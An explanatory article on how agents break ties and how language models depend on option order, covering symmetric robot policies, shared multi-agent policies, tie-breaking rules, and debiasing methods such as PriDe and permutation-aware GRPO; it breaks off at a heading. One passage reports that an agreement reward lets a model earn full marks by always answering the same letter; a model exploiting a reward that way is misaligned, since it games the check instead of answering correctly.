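An agent must break a tie when two or more actions are equally good and no compromise between them will do. A robot that starts to walk has to lift one foot first, and a buyer who needs one washing machine can't buy half of each. Always taking the option listed first makes repeated runs consistent. It also favours the same option every time, which matters little when a robot chooses a foot but a great deal when a buyer chooses between competing sellers.

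### A robot that cannot take its first step

Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023), in *Addressing imperfect symmetry*, call a state neutral if it is identical to its own mirror image. A humanoid robot standing straight, with both legs in the same pose, is in a neutral state. Suppose its policy is deterministic, so it always chooses the same action in the same state, and symmetric, so it chooses the mirrored action in the mirrored state. Let f(s) be the mirror image of state s, π(s) the action chosen in it, and g(a) the mirror image of action a. Then:

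f(s) = s, because the state is neutral

π(f(s)) = g(π(s)), because the policy is symmetric

π(s) = g(π(s)), putting s in place of f(s) in the second line

The action therefore has to be its own mirror image. This rules out lifting the left foot, because the mirror image of that action is lifting the right one. The robot can stand still or jump with both legs, but a symmetric jump leads to another neutral state. Abreu and colleagues point out that the robot can escape only if the environment adds a disturbance.

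Real robots always face small disturbances, but these may not be enough to break a tie, because a neural network's output usually changes gradually with its input. Suppose a symmetric policy lifts the left foot in proportion to how far the robot leans to the right, reaching 20 cm at 4 degrees. At 0.2 degrees, the foot rises only 1 cm.

A symmetric policy can avoid the problem by choosing at random. If it lifts the left or right foot with a probability of 50% each, the robot leaves the neutral state either way. However, many robot policies draw their actions from a normal distribution around one central action. In a neutral state, a symmetric policy's central action is its own mirror image, such as standing still or jumping, so most draws are small deviations from that action and few are a clear step.

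An agent does not have to break every tie. An investor can put half the money into each of two identical assets, and swapping the assets leaves this split unchanged. The holder of a passport option could not compromise this way, because the position halfway between long and short was the worst one.

### Agents that share one policy

Developers often train a team of similar agents with one shared network. According to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), this can make training faster and more stable, but it also makes agents behave identically when they observe the same things. A random policy lets their actions differ, but every agent still draws from the same probabilities.

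In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) use a simple game to show how much reward a team can lose this way. An even number of agents each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. Otherwise it earns nothing.

Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. If they share a policy, let p be the probability that an agent chooses 1. Each winning pattern has n/2 ones and n/2 zeros, and there are two such patterns, so the expected reward is

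2 × [p(1 − p)]^(n/2)

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so the best possible result is 2 × (1/4)^(n/2), or 2/2ⁿ. Four agents can reach at most 0.125 of the optimum.

The loss grows so quickly partly because the game requires particular agents to be in the same half. The table's last column shows what the best expected reward would be if any even split won.

| Agents | Fixed halves | Any even split |
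|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 0.176 |

The agents are interchangeable when any even split will do, so they only need some way to divide up the roles. If the halves are fixed in advance, the agents are not fully interchangeable, and each needs to know which half it belongs to.

Giving each agent its own number as an extra input solves both problems, because the network can learn that agents 1 and 2 play 0 while agents 3 and 4 play 1. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single network can act as the best policy for each agent if the input identifies the agent.

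Learning such a policy can still be difficult. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), agents had to reach the landmark of their own colour but could not observe that colour. An agent sharing the network needed a number to tell where to go, but the paper reports that even with numbers, learning for some agents interfered with learning for others.

Kuba and colleagues also tested shared weights on two simulated robot tasks, one with two agents and one with six. Sharing led to worse final policies, and the drop in performance was larger with six agents. This fits the result from the game, but the tasks may differ in other ways that affect how much sharing hurts.

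When the whole team receives the same reward, assigning roles by agent number is not unfair to any agent. Removing all differences between agents can do more harm. In Thakur and Singhal's landmark task, a penalty for depending on order left all three agents choosing the same action most of the time.

### How training breaks ties unasked

Many learning programs estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. If two estimates are equal, common software functions return the one with the lowest index. The programmer may never have thought of this as a rule for breaking ties. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that some language models follow a similar rule, always answering "A" when they are indifferent.

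An arbitrary first choice can become a learned preference. For example, an agent might have two buttons that each give a reward of 1 every time. Its estimate of each button's reward starts at 0, and each press moves the pressed button's estimate halfway towards the reward. The agent breaks the initial tie by index and presses button 1, which raises that button's estimate to 0.5. Button 2's estimate stays at 0, so the agent never presses it unless the program makes it explore. If both estimates started at 2, the agent would alternate between the buttons, because each press would lower the pressed button's estimate.

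*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports that a policy trained without a symmetry term kicked mostly with one foot, while a policy trained with the term chose the foot according to where the ball was. The first policy's preference did more than break ties, because it kept using the same foot when the ball's position favoured the other.

Language models can lose variety in their answers when training rewards agreement. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times without an answer key, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse this method and a simpler version in which an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it.

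Suppose two answers are equally good, and the model gives the first 51% of the time and the second 49%. If each answer's reward equals its probability, the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, and the average reward is 0.5002. Training raises the probability of the first answer because its reward is above average, which increases its reward further. An exact 50–50 split would give both answers the same reward, but any small deviation would grow.

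One way to prevent this is to add a term that pulls all the probabilities back towards an even spread. Hwang and Hwang find two thresholds for its strength relative to the agreement reward:

- Below 1/n, where n is the number of possible answers, the model almost always commits to the answer that was most likely at the start.
- Above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up spreading its answers evenly, whatever its starting point.

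In a simplified model of training on a single question with ten answers, these thresholds are 0.10 and 0.28, and between them the result depends on the starting probabilities. In the same model, a term that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can keep a correct answer available but cannot move it ahead of a more probable wrong one.

Hwang and Hwang also tested a bonus for rare answers. When training has almost settled on one answer, a group of G samples typically contains G − 1 copies of it and one other answer. The popular answer earns 1 for being in the majority. The bonus is the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, so the rare answer's bonus is larger by ln(G − 1). The rare answer therefore comes out ahead if the bonus has a weight above

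1 / ln(G − 1)

For groups of eight, that is 0.51. The researchers used a weight of 0.6 to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 128 maths problems. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of its answers were the same, excluding problems whose answers were nearly all the same from the start. After 200 training steps, 66 to 79% of the problems had collapsed without the bonus, compared with at most 1.9% with it.

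The effect of the bonus depended on where it entered the calculation. The training algorithm divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When the researchers added the same bonus after this division, 62 to 77% of the problems collapsed.

Preventing collapse also made a single answer less likely to be correct, at 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it. But at least one of 32 answers was correct on 71.0% of the problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1% without. Settling on one answer therefore helped when the model had only one attempt, but removed correct alternatives that a separate checker might have found.

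In another experiment, a small language model answered 64 questions, each with ten options, by giving a single letter. After training, it gave the same letter for most of the questions. A reward for agreement allows this, because always answering "D" earns full marks whether or not D is correct. Developers who train a model this way should check whether it is also learning to favour a letter.

### Four rules for breaking a tie

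If an agent will break a tie anyway, it is better to choose the rule deliberately. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 ties between two equally good sellers.

| Rule | Likely result | Do repeated runs agree? | Does reordering the sellers matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest index | The first seller gets all 1,000 sales | Yes | Yes |
| Random draw | Each seller gets about 469 to 531 sales, 95% of the time | Only if the program reuses the same random numbers | Not on average |
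| Relevant attribute | The seller with the better attribute gets all 1,000 sales | Yes | No |
| Rotation | Each seller gets 500 sales | Only if both runs start at the same turn | No, if the turns follow the sellers |

A relevant attribute is the best way to break a tie when there is one. A buyer choosing between two washing machines with the same price and rating may prefer the one that arrives sooner. The robot can kick with the foot nearer to the ball. But this only refines the comparison, so it cannot decide between options that are equal in every relevant respect.

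An attribute unrelated to merit is a poor tie-breaker. Choosing the seller whose name comes first in the alphabet would pass a reordering test, because the result is the same in any list order, but it would favour the same seller every time the same sellers tied.

Rotation is the most even rule for repeated choices between the same options. It needs a record of whose turn it is, and a seller that can predict its turn might raise its price slightly. Rotation offers little to people who are considered only once. If two equally qualified applicants tie for one job, the one who loses under rotation gains nothing when the next tie goes the other way, whereas a random draw would give each of them a 50% chance.

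Random draws can be uneven over short periods. In ten ties between two sellers, one seller gets at least eight sales about 11% of the time. Independent random draws also work badly when agents have to take different roles, as the shared-policy game shows. In that case, it is better to give each agent a fixed number.

### The case for a fixed order

The strongest argument for the lowest-index rule is that it can make training more repeatable. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies why two runs of the same learning program often produce different policies. If two actions have almost the same value, small errors in the estimates can make either one look better. With two such actions at each of H decisions, training can produce up to 2ᴴ different policies.

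Their method treats near-ties as ties. It goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first whose estimated value is within a tolerance r of the best. With r = 0, this is ordinary greedy selection with the lowest index as the tie-breaker.

Suppose the estimated values of actions 1 and 2 are 0.50 and 0.51 in one run and 0.51 and 0.50 in the next. A greedy agent chooses action 2 in the first run and action 1 in the second. With a tolerance of 0.03, the agent chooses action 1 in both runs.

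But the tolerance creates a new borderline. If action 1 is truly 0.03 worse than the best, small errors will put it inside the tolerance in some runs and outside it in others. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw the tolerance at random from a suitable range, so it is unlikely to fall very close to any true difference.

This doesn't guarantee the same policy every time. The guarantee is a weaker one called list replicability: for each problem there is a fixed list of k policies, and with high probability every run returns one of them. When the program can sample any action in any state, k is at most

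number of states × number of actions × number of steps + 1

The researchers tested the rule on a chain of eight decisions. At each one, the first action had a 52% chance of success and the second 48%, and any failure ended the attempt. Over 500 training runs, greedy selection produced 168 different policies, while a tolerance of 0.03 produced 12. On a five-by-five grid, where the agent could move right or up, the number of policies fell from 465 to 56 with a tolerance of 0.02. The most common route accounted for 9.2% of runs under greedy selection and 89.0% with the tolerance.

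The chain experiment shows how well the runs agree, but not how much performance a tie-breaking rule might lose to get that agreement. The first action was always the better one, so a rule that favoured it could only help. A tolerance of 0.03 is also very large for this task. Even the best policy has only about a 0.5% chance of completing all eight steps, so at the start of the chain an action certain to fail would still have been within the tolerance.

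On harder tasks, larger tolerances can make results steadier but lower scores. Zhang and colleagues found this when they trained agents on three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, 25 times per setting. But adding the rule raised the score on one Atari game by more than 10%.

Favouring one action is usually harmless for robot movements if the loss is small, but not when the actions are choices between people or companies. Suppose three sellers have quality scores of 90, 92 and 91, and the tolerance is 3 points. An agent following the rule buys from the first seller every time, although that seller has the lowest score. If another seller is listed first, the choice changes, so a rule that makes repeated runs agree can make an agent more sensitive to order.

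A program can break ties repeatably without favouring the first item. It could use a fixed formula to turn each tied seller's permanent ID and the decision's number into a random-looking number, then choose the seller with the highest. Anyone who repeated the decision would get the same result, and the order of the list would not matter. Over many decisions, sales would be spread about as evenly as with random draws.

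This resembles another standard that Zhang and colleagues discuss, which requires two runs with the same random seed to usually agree. They object that different seeds could still produce an enormous number of policies. That is a drawback for someone who wants one dependable policy, but a fair tie-breaker should produce variety across decisions.

### Encouraging symmetry in robots

Engineers often want a robot to use both sides equally well without making its policy so symmetric that it can't take a first step. Abreu and colleagues describe four common methods.

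Relabelling replaces left and right with roles. A robot that throws a ball can learn what the "throwing arm" and the "stabilising arm" should do, and the software assigns these roles before each throw. A walking robot can swap the roles of its legs with every step. The robot can then act from the neutral state because the software has already broken the tie. Some designs swap the leg roles every 0.5 seconds, a form of rotation that forces the robot to walk at a fixed rhythm.

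Mirroring the data gives the learning program a reflected copy of every experience. After a throw with the left arm, the program also receives the mirror image of that throw, made with the right. This doubles the data but doesn't guarantee a symmetric policy.

The structure of a symmetric network guarantees that its behavior is symmetric. For the same reason, the network can't leave a neutral state on its own, and engineers can't relax the symmetry during training.

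A symmetry loss adds a penalty when the policy acts differently in mirrored situations. *Learning Symmetric and Low-energy Locomotion* (2018) introduced a widely used version:

penalty = w × ‖π(s) − g(π(f(s)))‖²

The weight w sets how much symmetry matters compared with reward. The program can compute the penalty from the policy at any moment, whereas it could compute a reward for a symmetric gait only after the robot had completed a full cycle of steps.

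In a neutral state, this formula penalises the action that the robot needs. An action can be written as two numbers, the heights to which the left and right feet rise. Lifting only the left foot is (1, 0) and its mirror image is (0, 1), so the penalty, which is the squared distance between them, is 2. Standing still, (0, 0), and jumping, (1, 1), have no penalty because each is its own mirror image. But lifting the left foot a tenth as high has a penalty of only 0.02. The robot can therefore begin with a slightly uneven movement, which a strictly symmetric network would not allow in this state.

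Abreu and colleagues switch off the penalty near neutral states. Their program compares each sensor reading with its mirrored counterpart, scales the differences and averages them. If the average is below a threshold, the program leaves that state out of the penalty. Their method also adjusts the definition of a mirrored action during training, so a robot with one rusty arm can learn to use more force on that side.

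According to *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024), an earlier comparison on walking characters found that symmetry losses often worked better than mirrored data and about as well as symmetric networks. However, in *Echo in the Steps*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to cross widely spaced footholds and report that a mirror penalty alone can make the robot hop with both legs together. The neutral-state argument predicts this kind of movement.

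They added a penalty for sending similar commands to both legs while the robot is moving:

[max(0, cos(left leg's action, right leg's action))]²

The cosine is 1 when the commands point in the same direction and 0 or less when they are unrelated or opposed. The new penalty therefore discourages hopping but doesn't specify which foot goes first. It reduced the share of time with both feet on the ground from 80.6% to 30.8%.

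The robot also crossed the obstacles more often under a policy with both penalties than under one with neither (96.7% compared with 85.0%). This comparison doesn't show how much the second penalty contributed.

### When the world is not symmetric

All of these methods can cause mistakes when two situations look symmetric but are not. For example, if a robot with a symmetric policy learns to reach a goal in the north by moving north, it will also move east to reach a goal in the east. If there is an obstacle to the east, the robot will run into it.

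Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, show that such an error can spread beyond the place where it occurs. A learning program estimates the value of an action partly from the value of the state it leads to, so one wrong estimate affects the estimates for earlier states. If δ is the largest error in a single update, the final error can be as large as

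δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the program gives to rewards one step later. With γ = 0.99, the error can grow to 100 times its original size.

Their solution is to drop the symmetry only where it fails. The program trains two networks to predict what will happen next, one that must be symmetric and one that need not be. If the two predictions differ by an unusually large amount for some action in some state, the world is probably not symmetric there. A learned switch then uses an unconstrained policy in those cases and a symmetric one elsewhere. This method outperformed both enforcing symmetry strictly and loosening it everywhere in grid worlds, simulated walking and object-handling tasks.

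The switch would not help the humanoid take its first step in a perfectly symmetric world. Both networks could correctly predict the results of left and right steps, so they would agree and the symmetric policy would stay in control. If the robot chose from a short list of actions, the symmetric network would give both steps the same value and a tie-breaking rule could pick one. But if the network directly produced the joint movements, the robot would still be stuck. A designer can avoid this by requiring the estimated values to be symmetric but letting the final choice favour one side.

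## What reduces order dependence without retraining the model?

The most effective remedy without retraining is to ask the same question in several orders and combine the answers. Using just two orders, one the reverse of the other, can cut the flip rate by about 40%. Another method, which needs less compute, estimates the model's preference for each letter and divides it out, but about as many answers still depend on the order. Telling a model to ignore order usually does little. Shuffling the list before each decision treats the options equally on average but doesn't improve any single decision.

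### Dividing out the letter preference

Zheng and colleagues call their method PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It uses their split of a letter's probability into two factors, a prior for the letter and the model's belief in the option it labels.

The program first takes a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and asks each one under all K rotations. For each letter, it multiplies the K probabilities and takes the Kth root:

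prior(A) ∝ [P₁(A) × P₂(A) × … × P_K(A)]^(1/K)

Over the rotations, each letter is paired with every option once. The model's beliefs about the options therefore contribute the same factor to every letter, and this factor cancels when the program scales the priors to add up to 1. The program then averages the priors over the sampled questions, asks the model each remaining question once, and divides each letter's probability by its average prior, all without using the correct answers.

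Suppose a sampled question has two options, X and Y. When X is labelled A, the model's odds for A over B are 16 to 1. When Y is labelled A, they are 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds gives 16 × 1/4 = 4, and the square root is 2, so the model favours the letter A by 2 to 1.

On a later question, the model gives 60% to "light" at A and 40% to "heat" at B, or odds of 1.5 to 1 for light. Dividing by 2 gives 0.75 to 1, so heat now leads with 57%. If light had started with 90%, it would still lead with 82%. In real models, Zheng and colleagues also found that PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the model's second choice.

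A prior estimated on one subject also worked on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. Zheng and colleagues recommend re-estimating it when the type of question changes.

PriDe requires letter probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues approximated them by sampling 100 answers, which takes far more calls than asking a question in every rotation. Didenko and colleagues conclude that reordering is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text. Removing the letters is another option, but Didenko and colleagues cite accuracy losses of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on a test of common sense.

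### Asking in more than one order

Wei and colleagues proposed asking each question in one order and its reverse, multiplying each option's two probabilities, and choosing the option with the largest product. Ok and colleagues call this the reversal product. Here is an invented example:

| Option | Given order | Reverse order | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | 50% (at A) | 25% (at D) | 0.125 |
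| heat | 40% (at B) | 55% (at C) | 0.220 |
| solar | 6% (at C) | 8% (at B) | 0.005 |
| electrical | 4% (at D) | 12% (at A) | 0.005 |

The model would answer "light" in the given order, but "heat" has the largest product. Wei and colleagues found that the method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.3 to 4.6 points on six tests.

A program can also ask the question under all K rotations and then either average the probabilities or take a vote. The two methods can give different results. On the radiator question, Phi-3-mini chose a different option in each of the four rotations, so a vote would be a four-way tie. But in the three rotations where it was wrong, it still gave heat 44%, 44% and 32%. The other options got almost nothing in those rotations unless they were at A. Averaging therefore picks heat easily.

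Differences this large are unusual. Khan and colleagues found that voting and averaging were about equally accurate over four rotations. Averaging the log probabilities, which selects the same option as multiplying the probabilities, left the fewest flips in every setting where the model still did better than guessing.

Averaging over all rotations of a list gives the same answer whichever rotation the user starts with, so the flip rate over those rotations is zero by construction. Reversing the list can still change the answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, averaging over four rotations cut the disagreement between the original and reversed lists from 28% to 15%.

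The table shows how many model calls each method needs per question, on average.

| Method | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Reversal product | 2 | 2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| All rotations | 4 | 10 |

Long lists don't always need every rotation. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* had six open models rate texts on a five-point scale and varied the order in which the prompt described the five scores. Averaging over ten balanced orders brought the ratings closer to human ratings, though mainly for models with a strong position bias. Three orders gave 70% of this gain, and five gave 87%. Ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones.

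Repeating a single order ten times achieved only 8% of the gain, because the models were set to give their most probable answer, so the repeats were nearly identical.

### What each method changes

Ok and colleagues compared the methods on the same questions, using 41 model checkpoints and tests with at least three options. The table shows average proportional changes in flip rate and positional skew. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters for the correct answer.

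| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy gap (points) | Accuracy (points) | Same wrong answer in every rotation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | no change | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts but in different ways. PriDe mainly changes which options the model picks on questions where its answer flips when the options are reordered. It stopped the flipping on 3.5% of questions and introduced it on 2.7%. The reversal product stopped it on 15.9% and introduced it on only 0.9%.

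The difference matters when people use a test to rank models. Without a remedy, 15.4% of model pairs swapped ranks depending on which rotation the test used. PriDe left this figure unchanged, while the reversal product lowered it to 10.6%.

The two methods combine well partly because the reversal product can't remove every kind of letter preference. An option at A moves to D in the reverse order, and one at B moves to C. If a model's preference declines steadily from A to D, every option's two bonuses add up to the same total. But if the model prefers the outer letters, an option that starts at A gets a bonus in both orders.

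Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the models' scores. A preference that declined steadily from A to D had no effect on the answers from the reversal product, while a preference for the outer letters remained almost in full. PriDe largely removed both preferences.

Combining orders removes some of the influence of position, but its main weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. When the reversal product stopped a question from flipping, the resulting answer was wrong about 39% of the time. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that wrong option most often across the orders.

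Combining answers from different orders can make errors harder to notice, because a wrong answer that never changes may look reliable. Jev's unanimous answers were often wrong, and Song and colleagues found that voting over eight orders improved its accuracy only modestly.

Agreement between orders gives some information about whether an answer is correct. Khan and colleagues paired correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B with wrong ones and picked the answer in each pair that had more agreement across four rotations. This answer was the correct one about 80% of the time, compared with 78% when they used the model's confidence in a single order. For Qwen3-0.6B with weights compressed to 4 bits, the figures were 65% for agreement and 56% for confidence.

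Averaging also brings a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. With the options in a single order, the uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B gave its chosen option an average probability of 68% but was right only 49% of the time. Averaging over four rotations lowered the probability to 58% and raised the accuracy to 55%.

### More precise weights or more orders?

People who run a small model on their own computer can use a fixed amount of computing resources to store its weights more precisely or to ask each question in more orders. Khan and colleagues compared these choices in November 2026, measuring resource use by the amount of weight data the computer has to read. Reading 16-bit weights once counts as 1. The table shows accuracy on four tests combined.

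| Weights and orders | Cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 8 bits, one order | 0.52 | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 bits, two orders | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6 bits, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 bits, two orders | 0.53 | 40.4% | 64.8% |
| 4 bits, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |

One recommendation is to compress the weights to 6 bits and then ask each question in as many orders as the budget allows, up to four. Two orders at 6 bits use fewer resources than one order at 16 bits and are more accurate. Compressing to 4 bits to make room for extra orders is not worthwhile, because two orders at 4 bits use about the same resources as one order at 8 bits and are less accurate. At 3 bits both models were close to guessing, and more orders barely helped.

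Part of the 6-bit models' advantage is unrelated to order. With a single order, they already scored 1.8 and 0.9 points higher than the 16-bit models, a difference Khan and colleagues can't explain. The second order added another 2.4 and 2.3 points.

The estimates of how much weight data the computer reads are also approximate. The researchers left one large table of weights at 16 bits but counted it as compressed. If the computer reads that whole table each time, running two orders at 6 bits requires reading about as much data as running one at 16 bits, or slightly more. But a computer that processes all the orders of a question together reads the weights only once, so extra orders add almost nothing to the total. The study simulated the compression with a simple rounding method and covers only two very small models, so the best combination could be different for larger ones.

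### Does it help to ask for reasoning?

Reasoning before answering could reduce order dependence in two ways. First, a model that has already written "a radiator mainly gives off heat" only has to find the matching letter, so a small preference for A is unlikely to change its answer. Second, the model reasons after reading the whole list, so it can draw on every option.

Reasoning does little to reduce order dependence when it doesn't identify a clearly better option, as with two similar products or two decent essays. The order can also affect the reasoning, for example if the model starts with the first option and then generates reasons to keep it. This may be why reasoning made some models' test answers more consistent across orderings but not others'.

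The results for models that rate texts are also weak. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asking for a step-by-step check reduced the strength of the position preference by only 8%. The models already had to write feedback before giving a score, so the 8% is the effect of more structured reasoning rather than of any reasoning at all.

More reasoning effort didn't reliably help either. On one set of stories, a chi-squared measure of how unevenly OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B used the positions fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

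### Why instructions to ignore order often fail

In the same study, telling the models to ignore the order of the options reduced the position preference by just 1%. Similar instructions also failed with GPT-3.5 Turbo on test questions and made little difference in the shopping experiments.

One likely reason is that the instruction doesn't specify what to change. Correcting a preference for A requires information about how strong the preference is and whether it affected this answer. A model given only one order has no direct way to determine either.

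But that can't be the whole explanation, because giving the models information from another order helped little. When the researchers showed the models the score they had given under the standard order and asked them to score the text again, the preference fell by only 6%.

Instructions reduce order dependence more when they make the options easier to tell apart. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the position preference by 34%. Stating what the buyer wanted had a similar benefit in the shopping experiments. Developers should therefore use the prompt to explain what makes an option good.

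### Shuffling the list each time

When an agent makes a choice repeatedly, the simplest remedy is to shuffle the options each time. This takes no extra model calls and works even if nobody knows which position the model prefers. On the ACES shopping page, where GPT-4.1 favours the top-left product, shuffling eight identical products for each buyer would give each product an eighth of the sales on average.

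The product list has to be reshuffled each time the agent sees it, because a single fixed shuffle only gives the advantage to a different seller. It should also be a full shuffle, because rotating the list to a random starting point leaves most products with the same neighbours.

Shuffling the options doesn't change the model, so its answers still depend on the order as much as before. If an agent always books the first of two hotels, shuffling makes it book each one half of the time. That is reasonable when the hotels are equally good, but not when one is clearly better. Combining the agent's answers from both orders doesn't help either, because it picks each hotel once.

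Average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many individual choices still depend on label order. In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026), decision models chose from ordered scales, such as ratings, with the labels in random order. A second random order changed each model's average accuracy by less than one point, but the models made the same choice under both orders on only 58 to 78% of items.

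Shuffling also doesn't remove a preference for an option that holds wherever the option is placed. The models in that study tended to use only part of the scale, and this tendency weakened but remained when the labels were in random order. Similarly, a shopping agent that prefers a famous brand will still prefer it wherever the product appears.

Whether shuffling is enough depends on whether the person harmed by an unlucky order gets another chance. A seller who loses one sale because of the order can win the next, but a job applicant may have only one chance. An employer can show the model two applicants in both orders and have a person review the pair if the answers differ.

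## Can language models be trained or built to ignore order?

Training can make a language model much less sensitive to order, and changing how the model processes a list can remove the sensitivity almost completely. Trained models still change some answers when the order changes, especially if the labels or layout differ from those used in training. Making a model exactly invariant can reduce its accuracy, because models learn from ordered text, but retraining can restore it. Both approaches require access to the model's weights, so users of hosted models can't apply them.

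### Training on shuffled copies

The simplest approach is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on questions with the options reshuffled each time. In the radiator question, the model learns to answer A when heat comes first and C when heat comes third. Over many questions, each letter is correct equally often, so a preference for A only causes avoidable mistakes.

*Maya a1* tested whether Laya, a small decision model, could be trained to ignore order. Researchers at Intel retrained Laya on 2,818 questions, such as which department should handle a customer's message, and named the result Maya. They tested both models on 951 other questions, presenting each in three to six orders. Laya's answer changed with the order on 25.8% of the questions, and Maya's on 7.2%.

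Most of this improvement came from the retraining itself, not from shuffling. When the researchers retrained Laya on the same questions without shuffling, the flip rate was 11.4%. Accuracy rose from 69% to about 86% either way. The correct answers in the training questions were already spread evenly over the positions, which may be why shuffling added so little.

The effect of shuffling is also uncertain. Across runs with different random seeds, the flip rate ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it. The averages differ by only 2.8 percentage points, and one of the three unshuffled runs had a lower flip rate than two of the four shuffled ones.

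### Rewarding agreement between orders

Shuffled training treats each order as a separate question and never compares the model's answers across orders. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed PriDe, add this comparison in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model answers the same prompt several times and a program scores each answer. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

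In the permutation-aware version, a group contains answers to one question with its options in several orders. For a question with four options, the program uses the four rotations and the reverse of the original order, with eight answers to each, for 40 in total. For a comparison of two texts, it uses both orders. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The program then adds another point if the answer agrees with others in the group and subtracts one if it doesn't. With four options, an answer agrees if it picks the option chosen most often in the group. With two texts, it agrees if it matches a paired answer from the other order.

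Suppose a judge always picks the first of two texts, and text X is better than text Y.

| Order | Choice | Correctness | Agreement | Total | Compared with the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | X | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 above |
| Y, X | Y | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 below |

If a judge always picks the first of two texts, X and Y, it is right only when the better text, X, comes first. Ordinary GRPO puts the answers for each order in a separate group. All eight answers in a group are then the same, so none scores above average and the judge learns nothing. When both orders share a group, training makes picking the first text more likely when X comes first and less likely when Y does, so the judge has to start using the content of the texts.

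The agreement point makes no difference in this example, since both orders lose it, but it helped in practice. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 19.4% after ordinary GRPO. The rate fell to 16.9% with the agreement point, 15.8% with the shared group, and 12.0% with both.

Zheng and colleagues trained three models and tested them on four sets of paired texts and three multiple-choice tests. The table shows the average flip rate on the paired texts. Ordinary GRPO also used shuffled copies.

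| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 25% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39% | 23% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21% | 13% | 12% |

Ordinary training on shuffled copies accounts for most of the improvement. For Llama, the first column also overstates the benefit of training, because the untrained model answered directly while the trained one reasoned first. Asking the untrained model to reason first lowers its flip rate from 71% to 36%. When both models answer directly, training lowers the rate from 71% to 24%.

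Some of the answers that no longer change with the order after training settle on the wrong choice, as Ok and colleagues also found when they combined answers from two orders. On MT-Bench, with reasoning, the share of comparisons that Llama got right in both orders rose from 58.0% before training to 71.7% after, while the share it got wrong in both orders rose from 10.2% to 16.3%.

### Do the gains carry over?

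The gains carry over to new orders. The models trained on five orders of each four-option question, but the tests used all 24. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Qwen3-8B gave its most common choice for each question in an average of 48% of the orders before training and 72% after. Training Llama on all 24 orders took nearly five times as much compute and raised its majority-vote accuracy on a small version of MMLU by only two points.

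They carry over less reliably to new arrangements of the labels. In training, the first text was always A and the second always B, so swapping the texts changed both their positions and their letters. Zheng and colleagues also tested the trained Llama with each change alone. On PreferenceBench, another set of paired texts, its flip rate was 13% when both changed, 37% when only the letters changed and 33% when only the order changed.

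On JudgeBench, a harder set, changing only the letters flipped 21% of the verdicts and changing only the order flipped 55%. The paper doesn't report how often the untrained model's verdicts flipped under each change, so it is unclear how much training helped with either.

The evidence on new tasks is even narrower. Most test questions came from different sources than the training questions, but the models still had to pick one of four options or the better of two texts, always in English. These tests don't show whether the same training would help an agent choose from a shopping page or a list of 150 options.

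### Removing the order of a list

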